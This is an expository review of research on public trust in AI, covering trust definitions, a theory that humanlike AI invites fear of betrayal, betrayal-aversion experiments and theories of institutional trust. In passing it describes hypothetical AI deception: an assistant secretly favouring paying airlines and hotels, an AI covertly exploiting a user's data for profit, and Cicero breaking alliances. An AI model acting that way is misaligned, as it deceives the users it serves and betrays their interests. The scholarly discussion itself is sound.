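# Public trust in AI: humanlike systems, growing capability and the role of institutions

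## What it means to trust a machine, its maker and the institutions around it

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people are willing to depend on AI systems, and on the companies and authorities behind them, when something could go wrong. Research on it grew out of earlier studies of trust between people at work and of pilots' and plant operators' trust in automatic controls. It now covers chatbots that give medical advice, self-driving cars and assistants that book travel for their users. Psychologists run experiments on public trust, polling organisations track it, and philosophers dispute whether the phrase "trust in AI" makes sense.

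One theory predicts that people may trust AI less as it becomes more humanlike, because a system that seems to choose its actions can betray them. Other research finds that people's reactions to an AI product depend on how much they trust the companies, governments and other bodies behind it. Anyone testing either idea needs to be careful with the word "trust", which researchers use to mean a belief, an attitude or an act.

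### Trust between people

The usual starting point is a definition from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the person trusting, even if that person cannot monitor or control it. Vulnerability is essential because predictability alone does not amount to trust. Employees can predict that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news will do so again, but they do not trust that boss with bad news. The other party must also seem to act of its own volition, so a farmer who plants a crop and gambles on rain does not, on this definition, trust the weather.

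Mayer and his co-authors proposed three grounds on which people judge whether someone deserves trust. Ability means having the skills to do the job in question. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable, so a firm that consistently pursues profit at any cost has integrity only to people who accept that principle. Someone can meet some of these grounds and not others. A senior colleague may be brilliant and honest but have no particular attachment to a junior one, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake to them. Because ability is specific to a domain, a question about whether people trust someone should also specify the task.

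In this model, trust is a willingness, and people take a risk only when they act on it. Mayer and colleagues suggested that people weigh their trust against the risk they see in the situation and act if the trust is greater. The outcome then changes how they judge the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity the next time.

### From colleagues to machines

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), applied these ideas to autopilots, process controllers and navigation systems. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their version of the three grounds, ability became performance, which covers what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity became process, which covers whether how it works suits the situation and the operator can understand it. Benevolence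 became purpose, which covers why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that.

Purpose is harder to apply to a machine, because goodwill and loyalty are central to trust between people and an autopilot has neither. Lee and See argued in 2004 that automation carries the intentions of its designers. They added in passing that people may attribute intentions to the machine itself as it grows more sophisticated and takes on human characteristics such as speech, a description that fits chatbots rather well.

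Their other lasting contribution was the idea that trust should be calibrated to what a system can actually do, rather than maximised. Too much trust leads to misuse, as when pilots relied on an autopilot and failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. Operators in some paper mills trusted automatic controllers too little and rejected them, which is an example of disuse. A fall in public trust is therefore not necessarily bad, because people may have been trusting a system more than it deserved.

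### The man who distrusts a chatbot and takes its advice

Suppose a man tells a pollster that he does not trust chatbots. That evening he asks one whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets. It recommends paracetamol instead, and he takes paracetamol. Does he trust the chatbot?

The question combines four things that *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make the chatbot deserve trust, such as giving sound medical answers, and doesn't depend on what the man believes. Perceived trustworthiness is his impression of those qualities, which can be too favourable or too unfavourable. Trust is his attitude towards the chatbot, which is roughly what the pollster recorded. Reliance is his behaviour, in this case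 what he did with the tablets.

His behaviour isn't necessarily contradictory. He may have thought the stakes were low, or no pharmacist may have been open. Time pressure, workload and the effort of doing otherwise all affect whether people act on their attitudes, as Lee and See pointed out for machine operators. The word "chatbots" in the poll may also have made him think of something vague and slightly sinister, while that evening he was asking one product for one fact about painkillers.

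Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. The opposite mismatch, in which people say they trust a system but do not use it, is better known. We therefore cannot infer from growing use of AI that trust is growing, or from a poll showing low trust that people are about to stop using a product.

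Some researchers try to avoid relying on self-report by using the trust game, an experiment in which one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return. When an AI is the second player, the amount the first player gives serves as a measure of trust. But it is unclear what the first player is relying on, since an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does.

### Working well and meaning well

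The man could suspect that his chatbot gets drug interactions wrong, which would weaken his performance trust, the belief that a system works well. He could also suspect that it recommends whatever its owner earns money from, which would weaken his moral trust, the belief that a system is ethical and sincere.

Malle and Ullman, who study trust between humans and robots, built a questionnaire around this division. HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the questionnaire's sixteen items in four groups. The "reliable" and "capable" groups measure performance trust, with items such as "predictable" and "competent". The "sincere" and "ethical" groups measure moral trust, with items such as "candid" and "has integrity". Other scales separate the two kinds of trust less carefully. A widely used one for automation puts reliability and integrity in a single list,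 so a respondent who finds a system excellent but dishonest can get a middling score.

The match with the three older grounds is only rough. Ability corresponds to performance, and benevolence and integrity mostly correspond to morality. But Malle and Ullman count consistency as part of performance, whereas Mayer and colleagues treated consistency in a person's past actions as evidence of integrity. This creates an ambiguity when a maker keeps changing its product. If a chatbot behaves differently after an update, a user may think it has become less dependable, or may feel that somebody has betrayed their trust.

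Everett and colleagues argue that moral trust matters more now than it did for autopilots. When systems had limited functions, it was sensible to focus on performance. A route planner can be wrong, but it would be odd to call it insincere. A chatbot makes assertions in fluent sentences, some of them false, so it is natural to ask whether it is being honest with the user.

Motive becomes an even more pressing question when systems act for people. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, imagine a user who thinks of an assistant as a friend that books holidays to suit the user's preferences, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Every booking might go through smoothly, and a questionnaire about reliability and competence would not reveal this bias.

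The evidence that people weigh things this way is suggestive. In a meta-analysis that Everett and colleagues cite, performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI, but it counted for relatively less with chatbots and socially situated robots than with general algorithms and automated vehicles. A preprint covering 20 systems found that performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. Conversation can't be the whole explanation, since drones don't converse, and the power to do serious harm probably matters too. None of this suggests that people stop caring whether a system works.

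### The system, the company and the overseers

The holiday bookings go wrong because of a decision somebody made at a company, so it is unclear whom or what the user had been trusting. Manzini and her co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, separate the assistant from its developer and hold that each must be competent and aligned with the user's interests and values. They use "alignment" to cover both benevolence and integrity.

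Under this scheme, the man with the painkillers could be let down in four ways. The chatbot may not know enough pharmacology. It may have picked up aims that nobody intended. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant trained further on an internet forum where non-experts swap advice. Its advice would sound compelling but be unsafe. The company may lack the expertise to build a medical product or keep his health data secure. Or it may have the expertise but also have commercial interests that conflict with his. He can't easily tell these problems apart because, unlike the developer, he doesn't know what the system optimises for or which safety checks it passed.

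People can also trust the bodies that oversee AI. Manzini and colleagues see regulators, auditors, standards bodies and civil society organisations as "custodians of public trust" because, they argue, a company's own safeguards may give way under commercial pressure. They compare this with medicine, where a patient who knows nothing of a doctor's motives can still feel confident in a hospital because professional norms, certificates and laws govern what happens there. Some philosophers would call this confidence and keep "trust" for cases where a person has a view of the other party's motives. Social scientists more often speak of institutional trust, meaning trust in organisations and systems of rules, such as governments, companies, courts and regulators. Separate theories address how institutional trust might spread to a new technology or fail to.

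People distinguish between these objects of trust to some degree. Lee and See cite research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on the supervisor's ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on whether they felt it supported them and treated them fairly. Some questionnaires mix the objects together. Among the scales that Everett and colleagues tabulate, one for trust in automation includes the statement "The developers are trustworthy", and another has respondents rate how assured they feel because a reputable institution made the system. When researchers use such a scale to measure trust in AI, any correlation they find with trust in institutions comes partly from the scale's own questions.

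### Can anyone trust a machine at all?

Many philosophers would say that the man with the tablets does not and could not trust the chatbot. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) sets out the orthodox view that trust is reliance plus something only an agent can have, such as goodwill or a commitment it ought to honour. In the standard example, the people of Königsberg supposedly relied on Immanuel Kant's daily walk to tell the time. If Kant had stayed in bed one day, they would have been inconvenienced but could hardly have felt betrayed, because he had promised them nothing. Software has no goodwill and makes no commitments, so on this view anyone who talks of trusting it is either speaking loosely or mistaking it for a kind of person. Several ethicists therefore reject the phrase "trustworthy AI". *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) connects their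 objection to decades of philosophical analysis of trust.

Other philosophers define trust more broadly. Viehoff reports that, for Nguyen, trusting something means relying on it without stopping to question it, so a climber can trust a rope. Nickel, writing about medical AI, holds that a doctor trusts a diagnostic system by giving it discretion over something valuable and expecting it to serve its proper function. If the system fails, Nickel places the blame on its designer.

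The psychologists Everett and colleagues reply that even if the philosophers are right about what trust is, people can still treat AI systems as social agents, and the evidence is that they do. People apply social rules to computers and perceive personalities in them. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

This reply seems sufficient for studying public opinion. If the man feels deceived when he learns that his chatbot was steering him towards a sponsor, the feeling is real and will affect what he does next, whether or not a philosopher would consider it justified. The theory of betrayal by humanlike machines also depends on this feeling.

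The objection still has some value as a warning about responsibility, however, because talk of trustworthy AI can draw attention away from the people who built the system and towards the system itself. But Viehoff argues that a concept of trust too narrow to cover machines also limits people's ability to distrust them, which the critics have overlooked. Under such a concept, the man who suspects that his chatbot is not on his side could complain only about its error rate.

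### Which trust, in what, since when

Everett and colleagues organise their review around six principles. People base their trust on the impressions they form, so engineers cannot program it into a machine. Trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are distinct. Trust concerns morality as well as performance. It also depends on the system, the person doing the trusting and what that person stands to gain.

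A single figure for "trust in AI" is therefore hard to interpret. In a survey of 48,340 people worldwide, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted it more in healthcare than in human resources. A systematic review put average trust at about 47 on a hundred-point scale in Spain and 80 in Malaysia, though some of that gap may come from differences in sampling or in how people use rating scales. People are also less likely to see an AI's unfair decision as unjust when they benefit from it. Everett and colleagues conclude that the question "Do people trust AI?" should be replaced by "Trust which AI to do what?" Mayer and his co-authors asked a similar question about trust in people three decades earlier.

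Changes in trust over time are also hard to measure, because much of the research measures trust only once, and the algorithms in experiments of ten years ago have little in common with the chatbots people use now. A difference between an old study and a new one may reflect a change in the public, in the machines, or merely in what people think of when they hear "AI". A study may also compare trust in a system with trust in a less humanlike version of it, or in a person doing the same job, rather than with trust in the past.

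A report that trust in AI is falling could mean that people think the systems work less well, or that they have come to doubt the systems' honesty. They may have lost trust in one chatbot, the company that sells it or the government that is supposed to supervise both. People may keep using the chatbot in any of these cases. The evidence has to show which kind of trust has fallen, in whom or what, and since when.

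## The theory that a more humanlike AI can be trusted less

Makers of voice assistants and self-driving cars often give their products a name, a gender and a voice, hoping people will trust them more. Vanneste and Puranam (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency* that this can instead reduce trust, because people may come to see the product as something that could betray them. Their paper is theoretical management research that builds on earlier findings about how people trust one another.

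The model centers on perceived agency, the extent to which people see a system as having intentions and making its own choices. Trust between people, as Mayer and colleagues define it, presupposes agency. A working-paper version of *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency* points out that researchers on older technology therefore wrote of "confidence" in machines rather than trust. People typically see modern AI as having more agency than other technologies but less than humans.

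The two researchers explain why in *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, a plain-language account of the model in INSEAD Knowledge. Older AI followed fixed rules that its designers wrote. Neural networks learn from data, so their behaviour is harder to predict, and users who can't tell how a system reached a conclusion are more likely to assume that it has agency. A human name or voice strengthens that impression, because people normally credit humans with agency. Human features matter to the theory only to the extent that they make a system seem to choose, which a cartoon face on a ticket machine doesn't do. A program that trades shares all night may seem to make many choices even though it has no face.

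### Three effects of perceived agency

An AI that seems more agentic also seems more capable, and so does its designer. This raises trust mainly through perceived ability, though the researchers add that humanlike features can also make a system seem benevolent.

Perceived agency also changes whose trustworthiness matters. When a system looks like a tool, people hold its designer responsible for what it does, so they consider whether to trust the designer. As the system seems to act more independently, they pay more attention to the AI's own trustworthiness. INSEAD Knowledge compares this to a puppet whose strings become harder to notice the livelier it gets. Whether the shift raises or lowers trust depends on whether people trust the AI more than its designer. A hospital with an excellent reputation could lose trust by giving its appointment system a personality, because patients would think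 less about the hospital and more about an unfamiliar character. A company that people dislike could gain trust by doing the same thing, which implies that the least trusted firms have the most to gain from a charming assistant.

Betrayal aversion works against trust. It means disliking a loss more when another agent's choice caused it than when chance did. Someone who loses money because of an assistant that seemed to be on their side may feel betrayed in a way they wouldn't if a spreadsheet had caused the loss. People who expect that feeling will be more reluctant to depend on the assistant. The more agentic the AI seems, the more betrayed they would expect to feel.

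Extra agency can raise or lower trust overall, because some of its effects increase trust, others reduce it, and the theory doesn't specify their sizes. *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency* suggests that trust might fall as AI succeeds at the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing and tries to tell a machine from a person. Because the theory allows either result, both a rise and a fall in trust can seem to confirm it. A fall could also have other causes, such as the uncanny valley (unease at figures that look almost human) or a feeling that machines threaten what makes humans special. The theory is testable only if it specifies when trust should rise and when it should fall.

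### Context and experience

Vanneste and Puranam derive their propositions from the three effects. Several concern how trust varies with the context in which people meet the AI, and several concern how trust changes as people learn from what the AI does.

People have more reason to expect betrayal in some contexts than in others. The expectation matters little when a system has hardly any opportunity to act against its user, so a friendly voice on a pocket calculator should not reduce trust. It matters more for a holiday-booking assistant like the one Manzini and colleagues imagine. The reputation of the organisation behind the product also matters. A trusted organisation should earn more trust with a system that looks like its tool, at least if people have no independent reason to trust the system.

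Perceived agency also affects what people conclude from experience, because it changes who gets the blame or the credit. If a navigation program sends a driver into a lake and the driver sees it as a tool, the driver should think worse of the company that made it and perhaps of its other products. If the driver sees it as an agent, more of the blame should fall on the program. The company's reputation would then suffer less when its product fails, but the company would also get less credit when the product works.

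Experience should also weaken the effect of appearances on perceived ability. At first, a confident human voice may be the user's main evidence of what the system can do. After a hundred tasks, the user knows how many went wrong. A humanlike design could therefore win trust early and lose it later if the system proves less capable than it sounded.

INSEAD Knowledge lists four ways developers try to increase trust in an AI system: making it more autonomous, making it more reliable, explaining its decisions and making it more humanlike. Under this theory, autonomy and humanlikeness carry the clearest risk of lowering trust because both increase perceived agency. The researchers suggest that designers could also adjust perceived agency to lower trust where people rely too heavily on an AI, as studies have documented in some medical uses. This fits the idea of calibrated trust, but designers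 would need to know in advance whether an adjustment will raise or lower trust.

### The experiment behind betrayal aversion

The theory borrows the idea of betrayal aversion from research on people. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested whether people treat trusting a stranger like any other gamble or demand something extra for the risk of betrayal. They recruited 145 students in the Boston area and had the deciding players choose between a guaranteed $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8.

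The game had three versions, which differed in how the outcome was determined. In the trust game, a second player, the trustee, chose either to give each player $15 or to keep $22 and leave the first player with $8. The risky dictator game had the same possible payoffs, but a draw from an urn of marbles determined the outcome and the second player made no choice. The third version also used the urn but had no second player.

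Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked players how high the chance of getting $15 rather than $8 would have to be for them to prefer the risk to the certain $10. If the true chance was at least that high, the player took the risk, and otherwise the player got $10. The answer could not change the true chance, so players had no reason to misstate the minimum they would accept. Someone who cared only about the average payout would require a chance of (10 − 8) ÷ (15 − 8), or about 29%.

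On average, players required a 37% chance of the fair split when the urn decided and there was no second player, 32% when the urn decided for both players, and 54% when a person decided. Only 9 of the 31 trustees (29%) chose the fair split. If we treat dollars as a measure of how good an outcome feels, a rough calculation from the averages suggests that $8 from the urn felt like a little under $8 when there was a second player, while $8 from a betrayer felt like about $4.

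Betrayal is one of several possible explanations for the gap. Players may also have disliked giving up control to another person, having to judge a stranger's honesty, or putting the stranger in an awkward position. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledged that their data could not distinguish between these explanations. They favoured betrayal because, in other experiments, employers had paid to punish workers who responded to a generous wage by shirking, which a dislike of losing control would not explain.

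Later studies have mostly supported them. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found the same general pattern in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Another worry was that loss aversion, a strong dislike of losses from any source, had inflated the gap. To test this, *What you don't know won't hurt you* varied how players' uncertainty about the other person was resolved, and still found a substantial effect of betrayal aversion.

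But *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* reports two laboratory studies, with 841 participants in total, that found no sign of betrayal aversion. The researchers made sure that participants thought they had the same chance of winning in the trust game as in a lottery, and participants were more willing to risk money on a person than on the lottery. One proposed reason is that people feel uneasy about showing someone distrust, even when they doubt that the person is trustworthy.

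The difference may come partly from the method. Bohnet and Zeckhauser could not rule out that asking people for a required probability affects them differently from asking them to make a plain choice. But if the later result is right, it creates a problem for the theory about AI, because humanlike design could raise trust instead of lowering it. People who find it rude to distrust a person might also find it a little rude to distrust a machine that talks like one. Vanneste and Puranam's three effects do not include this reason for trust.

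### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Vanneste and Puranam. Suppose a user gains 10 from a successful task and loses 20 from a failed one. A tool that succeeds 80% of the time is then worth an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 per task.

If a humanlike system does the same work but each failure also feels like a betrayal, the user's loss per failure rises by 20, to 40. With a success rate of 85%, the system is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5, and the user would prefer the tool even though it fails more often. If the humanlike system's success rate rises to 99%, it is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 40 = 9.5, and the user would prefer it by a wide margin.

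| Success rate | Value as a tool | Value as a humanlike system |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0 |
| 85% | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 88% | 6.4 | 4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.5 |

At any given success rate, the humanlike version is worth less than the tool, but the gap shrinks from 4 points to 0.2 as failures become rare. To match the tool, the humanlike system can fail at most 60% as often, or 12% of the time if the tool fails 20% of the time. Humanlikeness lowers trust and success raises it, so trust should fall when a system becomes humanlike faster than it becomes reliable. The paradox therefore occurs only while failures are not yet rare. A company that improves its assistant's manner and accuracy together might see trust fall for a while and then recover.

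The size of the effect depends on how many failures feel like betrayals. Few people would take it personally if a chatbot miscounted the days in a month. If only half of the 85% system's failures felt like betrayals, it would be worth 4, the same as the tool. A rare betrayal might also hurt more than a common one, particularly if success has encouraged the user to hand over more important tasks. Even so, a betrayal by the 99% system would have to count as a loss of 570, rather than 20, to bring the system's value down to 4. A loss that large seems far-fetched for a restaurant booking, but perhaps not when the task involves someone's life savings.

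Trust depends on the rates a user expects. A humanlike voice can make a system seem more capable, which raises the expected success rate without changing the real one. If a voice persuades people that a system with an 85% success rate succeeds 95% of the time, they will value it at 7.5 until they have used it enough to learn the real rate.

### Do people think that chatbots choose?

Betrayal aversion can affect trust in chatbots only if people see them as agents to some degree, and the evidence suggests that the degree is modest. Sentience Institute (2025) describes a study in which 975 people rated 26 entities, including AI systems. On average, they placed the AIs between inanimate objects and ants for agency, which included planning and acting. People do not generally expect loyalty from something with so little agency. But that average covers robots, chatbots and self-driving cars, and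 a questionnaire rating may not capture how a chatbot seems to someone talking with it.

*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) studied reactions to something closer to a betrayal. People read about an AI that revealed, after many years, that it had been using a person's information to improve itself and increase profit. Of the 28 respondents, 15 had mixed feelings, six thought the behaviour was good and six thought it was bad. Those who objected mostly mentioned the lack of consent or uncertainty about how the data was being used. Five suggested that the user should have known better, and one remarked that "the AI is being AI". Nobody described it as a matter of the AI's loyalty. Their complaints suggest that they saw a problem with data practices rather than a betrayal by a companion. However, this was a small group judging a written story, and people whose own assistant had confessed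 to this might react less calmly.

People may also respond differently to different human qualities. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* reports an experiment in which 410 participants rated the mental capacities of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and could revise their decisions after seeing a model's advice. Participants who thought the model more intelligent were more likely to take the advice, while those who attributed more capacities related to experience to it, such as feelings, were less likely to. The link with intelligence fits the claim that seeming capable raises trust. The link with experience is harder to interpret, because people might expect poor advice from a machine with feelings without fearing that it would betray them. These correlations also do not show that making a model seem more intelligent would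 cause people to follow its advice.

*Agency Effects on Robot Trust in Different Age Groups* (2024) tested this more directly by varying how autonomous a robot seemed. It found no difference in trust, although the results were preliminary and participants' ages confounded them. So far, there is more evidence that people differ in how they perceive AI than that raising an AI's perceived agency changes their trust in it.

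### Can a machine betray anyone?

A financial experiment in Kormylo's *A Jagged Little Pill* (2023) provides the most detailed evidence on whether betrayal aversion extends to machines. In the experiment, 275 people recruited online played an investment game over 40 rounds. In each round they could decide how much to invest or leave the decision to an adviser. Some had an MBA student called Brandon, who appeared on a video call in professional clothes. Others had an algorithm, shown as a simple graphic. Both advisers gave the same advice because the same program generated it.

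After ten rounds, some participants learned that the adviser might occasionally over-invest on purpose, which Kormylo treated as a risk of betrayal. Others learned that it might make an accidental error, and a control group received no warning. The warning of betrayal reduced use of the human adviser by about 16 percentage points, while the warning of an accidental error had no detectable effect. The warning of betrayal did not reduce use of the algorithm. In a second experiment, with university students and a different human adviser, the warning of betrayal reduced use of the human adviser by 12 points, though the statistical evidence was weaker.

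Kormylo had expected people to show some betrayal aversion towards the algorithm, but less than towards a person. The published version of the study, *Till Tech Do Us Part*, reports none towards the algorithm. It also found that avoiding the human adviser reduced participants' subsequent earnings by 20%. Similarly, *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?* (Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, 2025) found that participants trusted humans less than a machine that copied human choices, and were angrier at the humans.

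These results fit the lower end of Vanneste and Puranam's scale, where a system seems to have little agency and betrayal hurts little. They don't show what happens when a system seems to have more agency. Kormylo's algorithm had no name, face or voice, so the experiment did not test whether participants would have feared betrayal by an algorithm with a human name, such as Brandon.

People sometimes expect an AI to betray them. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that players in five games cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was making the other side's decisions, because they expected it to be selfish. But expecting betrayal more often is different from finding each betrayal more painful. In the worked example, expecting more betrayal would lower the expected success rate and leave the betrayal cost at 20. An experiment that measures only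 how much people trust an AI cannot distinguish between the two.

Research on ordinary products raises another problem for the theory. Kormylo describes a study by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose between two air bags. With one, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% chance of dying; with the other, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. The second was safer, yet only about a third of participants chose it. An air bag has no intentions, so perceived agency can hardly explain why its failure would feel like a betrayal.

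An air bag does have a duty to protect. Kormylo cites evidence that people judge a betrayal more harshly when the betrayer had such a duty, as when a soldier rather than someone in an unrelated job commits treason. If the same is true of AI, a medical chatbot that fails could make people feel betrayed because of its job, however mechanical it sounds. Removing its name and friendly manner would then do less to soften people's reaction to a failure than the theory implies. People may also feel betrayed by the company behind the product, in which case drawing attention back to the designer would not help either.

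### The critique and the reply

Six months after the theory appeared, the same journal published *Delineation of Reasoning, Intentional Disclosure, and the Potential for Harm*, which Killoran, Park and Kietzmann (2024) presented as an extension of the theory. They questioned the original model on the three points named in their title. Vanneste and Puranam (2024) replied in *Trust and Generative Artificial Intelligence* with a focus on generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content.

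Opacity helps make an AI seem agentic. Under the theory, a system that shows how it reached a conclusion should therefore look more like a mechanism, and betrayal by it should seem less painful. But a chatbot explains itself in fluent sentences, often in the first person, and may appear to weigh alternatives and change its mind. This could look much like deliberation to a reader, so explanations might make the system seem more agentic even as they make it easier to understand.

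Cicero, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, makes betrayal by an AI easier to picture. Diplomacy players negotiate alliances and often break them, so a system playing the game can leave an ally exposed, much as the trustees in Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment could leave the first player with $8. The theory can largely set aside the philosophical question of whether such a system truly betrays anyone, because anticipated betrayal affects trust as long as people believe a machine could do it. Cicero matters mainly because it could make that belief more common.

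In the worked example, greater potential harm would raise the basic loss from failure for both the tool and the humanlike system, apart from any betrayal. But Kormylo models the pain of betrayal as depending on both the amount of harm and the depth of the relationship. If this is correct, humanlikeness reduces trust more when the potential harm is greater, so a warm voice that reduces trust only slightly in a recipe app could reduce it a lot in an assistant that manages someone's pension.

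## Theories of how trust in institutions shapes reactions to technology

Someone deciding whether to let an AI assistant manage a pension can't inspect its training, and most people would learn little from trying. But they can find out who sells the assistant, whether a financial regulator supervises the seller, and who has to pay if the money disappears. These facts reveal little about the software itself, but ordinary customers can understand them, so they often rely on them instead of judging the software.

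Psychologists who study risk use the term "social trust", which *Salient value similarity, social trust, and risk/benefit perception* (Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth, 2000) defines as a willingness to rely on the people responsible for managing technology, medicine and other matters of public safety. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) gives the example of a walker in April who hears on the radio that there is a 5% chance of rain and leaves the umbrella at home. The walker has never met the forecaster but trusts the role and the expertise behind it, so whether the walker expects rain depends partly on an opinion about forecasters.

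In two British postal surveys, one about mobile phones and one about former industrial land, Eiser and White found high trust in scientists and doctors and low trust in businesses and national government. Respondents also highly trusted friends and family, although those in the phone survey thought they knew more about the risks than their peers. Eiser and White suspect that people instead answered the easier question of whether they trust their friends in general. A poll about trust in AI companies could have a similar problem if respondents answer with their opinion of big business.

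### Acting without full knowledge

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argues in *Trust and Power* (2017), a translation of work from the 1960s and 1970s, that trust allows people to act at all. The future contains far more possibilities than anyone can plan for, and a person who tried to prepare for each of them would never do anything. Trust lets people "prune the future" to a manageable size. For example, a customer who hands over a pension stops considering the possibility that the seller will be out of business in twenty years, even without proof that it won't be.

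*Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (Luhmann, 2000), an essay from 1988, distinguishes trust from confidence. People who leave the house each morning without a weapon have confidence, because they don't consider doing anything else. Parents who hire a babysitter need trust, because they could have stayed at home. When something goes wrong, people who had confidence blame outside circumstances, while people who trusted regret their own decision.

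This distinction is useful for AI because people choose to open a chatbot but don't choose the program that a bank uses to score their loan application, and may not know that it exists. Luhmann expected people without trust to withdraw, as when investors keep their money out of industry or patients put off seeing a doctor. He expected people without confidence to stay in a system they can't leave and feel alienated from it. If he was right, a company could detect lost trust in its chatbot from usage figures, but lost confidence in automated lending might appear only as general bitterness about banks.

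The two losses can also reinforce each other. Luhmann gives the example of wealthy Brazilians who invest in unneeded apartment buildings instead of industry, which weakens the economy and gives everyone less reason for confidence in it. But he noted that people with a low opinion of bureaucracy or big corporations often have good experiences with their own bank or doctor, and he thought these experiences might protect the wider system. A person could likewise think badly of the AI industry but fairly well of the chatbot they use every day.

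### Where the public meets the experts

In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the British sociologist Anthony Giddens describes modern life as dependent on "expert systems", bodies of professional and technical knowledge such as medicine and aviation. The term is unrelated to the early AI programs of the same name. Most people have little idea how these systems work, and they can't opt out of them altogether. They deal with the systems at "access points", where they meet a representative such as a doctor, a travel agent or a flight attendant.

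Access points, where people meet a system's representatives, can build trust in the system or damage it. Airline passengers know that their safety depends on the whole aviation system rather than on the cabin crew, but Giddens thought the crew's calm good cheer probably reassured them as much as any announcement of safety statistics. He also argued that patients would trust medical staff less if they knew about all the mistakes made on the wards. An investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice may move to a savings account and even resolve to hold only gold, but giving up money completely would mean a life of self-sufficient poverty.

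A chatbot is an access point to the company that made it, and often to medicine or law as well. The man with the blood-pressure tablets saw only its courteous, fluent answer, and the even tone reassured him as a flight attendant's smile reassures passengers.

A flight attendant who looks frightened gives passengers information about the flight, but a chatbot's manner is largely the result of design. It can sound just as calm when its answer is wrong, so its composure is poor evidence that the system behind it is working well. The chatbot also does the expert work itself, whereas a flight attendant does not fly the plane. One dentist's carelessness reflects mainly on that dentist, but millions of people use copies of the same chatbot, so someone who reads about another user's bad experience has good reason to expect the same treatment. They may blame the chatbot rather than its maker if, as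 Vanneste and Puranam predict, a system that seems to act for itself draws attention away from its designer.

### Does trust leave faster than it arrives?

The psychologist Paul Slovic proposed the asymmetry principle, which holds that trust is easier to destroy than to create. Eiser and White quote a saying with the same meaning, that trust comes on foot but leaves on horseback. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that public disputes over dangerous technologies were a side effect of American participatory democracy, amplified by social and technological changes that systematically destroyed trust, rather than a result of ignorance or irrationality.

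His evidence came from a study in which he and his colleagues showed people 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant. Some were good news, such as that the plant kept good records of its operations and fuel shipments, and others were bad news, such as that its record keeping was poor. The bad news lowered people's trust in the managers more than the good news raised it.

One reason may be that people find bad behaviour more revealing. They need to see many honest acts before they call someone honest, but a single lie may be enough for them to call someone dishonest. Expectations could also explain part of the result. Most people presumably assume that a nuclear plant keeps proper records, so hearing that it does tells them nothing new. They would be more surprised to hear of good records at a firm known for shredding documents.

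Later research supports the idea that people's existing beliefs affect how they react to news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which reactions depended on both initial trust in the industry and whether the news was good or bad. People tend to accept news that fits their existing attitude and find reasons to discount the rest. A well-regarded organisation can therefore keep people's trust after some bad news, while a distrusted one may get little credit for good behaviour.

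Eiser and White found that information about policies, whether good or bad, affected trust more than information about single events, presumably because a policy covers many cases. If this holds for AI, a chatbot's wrong answer should damage trust less than the discovery that its maker had decided to skip a safety test. They also identified a type of error that increases trust, most plausibly a false alarm, since an expert who warns too readily at least seems to care about the public. People also still trust doctors, even though doctors make mistakes that are sometimes fatal. So the asymmetry principle describes many cases fairly well, but it doesn't show that trust can only decline.

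### Trust and perceived risk

If people rely on institutions because they can't judge a technology themselves, institutional trust should matter most for the technologies they understand least. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) tested this in *Perception of Hazards* by asking 91 participants to rate the risks and benefits of 25 hazardous technologies and activities, their own knowledge of each one, and their trust in the authorities that managed it.

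For hazards people knew little about, those who trusted the authorities more saw smaller risks and larger benefits, and the correlation was strong. For hazards they knew well, the researchers found no significant correlation. They reasoned that people use trust as a substitute when they don't know enough to judge a hazard themselves. Trust also helped to explain why people who see a technology as risky tend to see it as useless, since that link weakened once the researchers controlled for trust.

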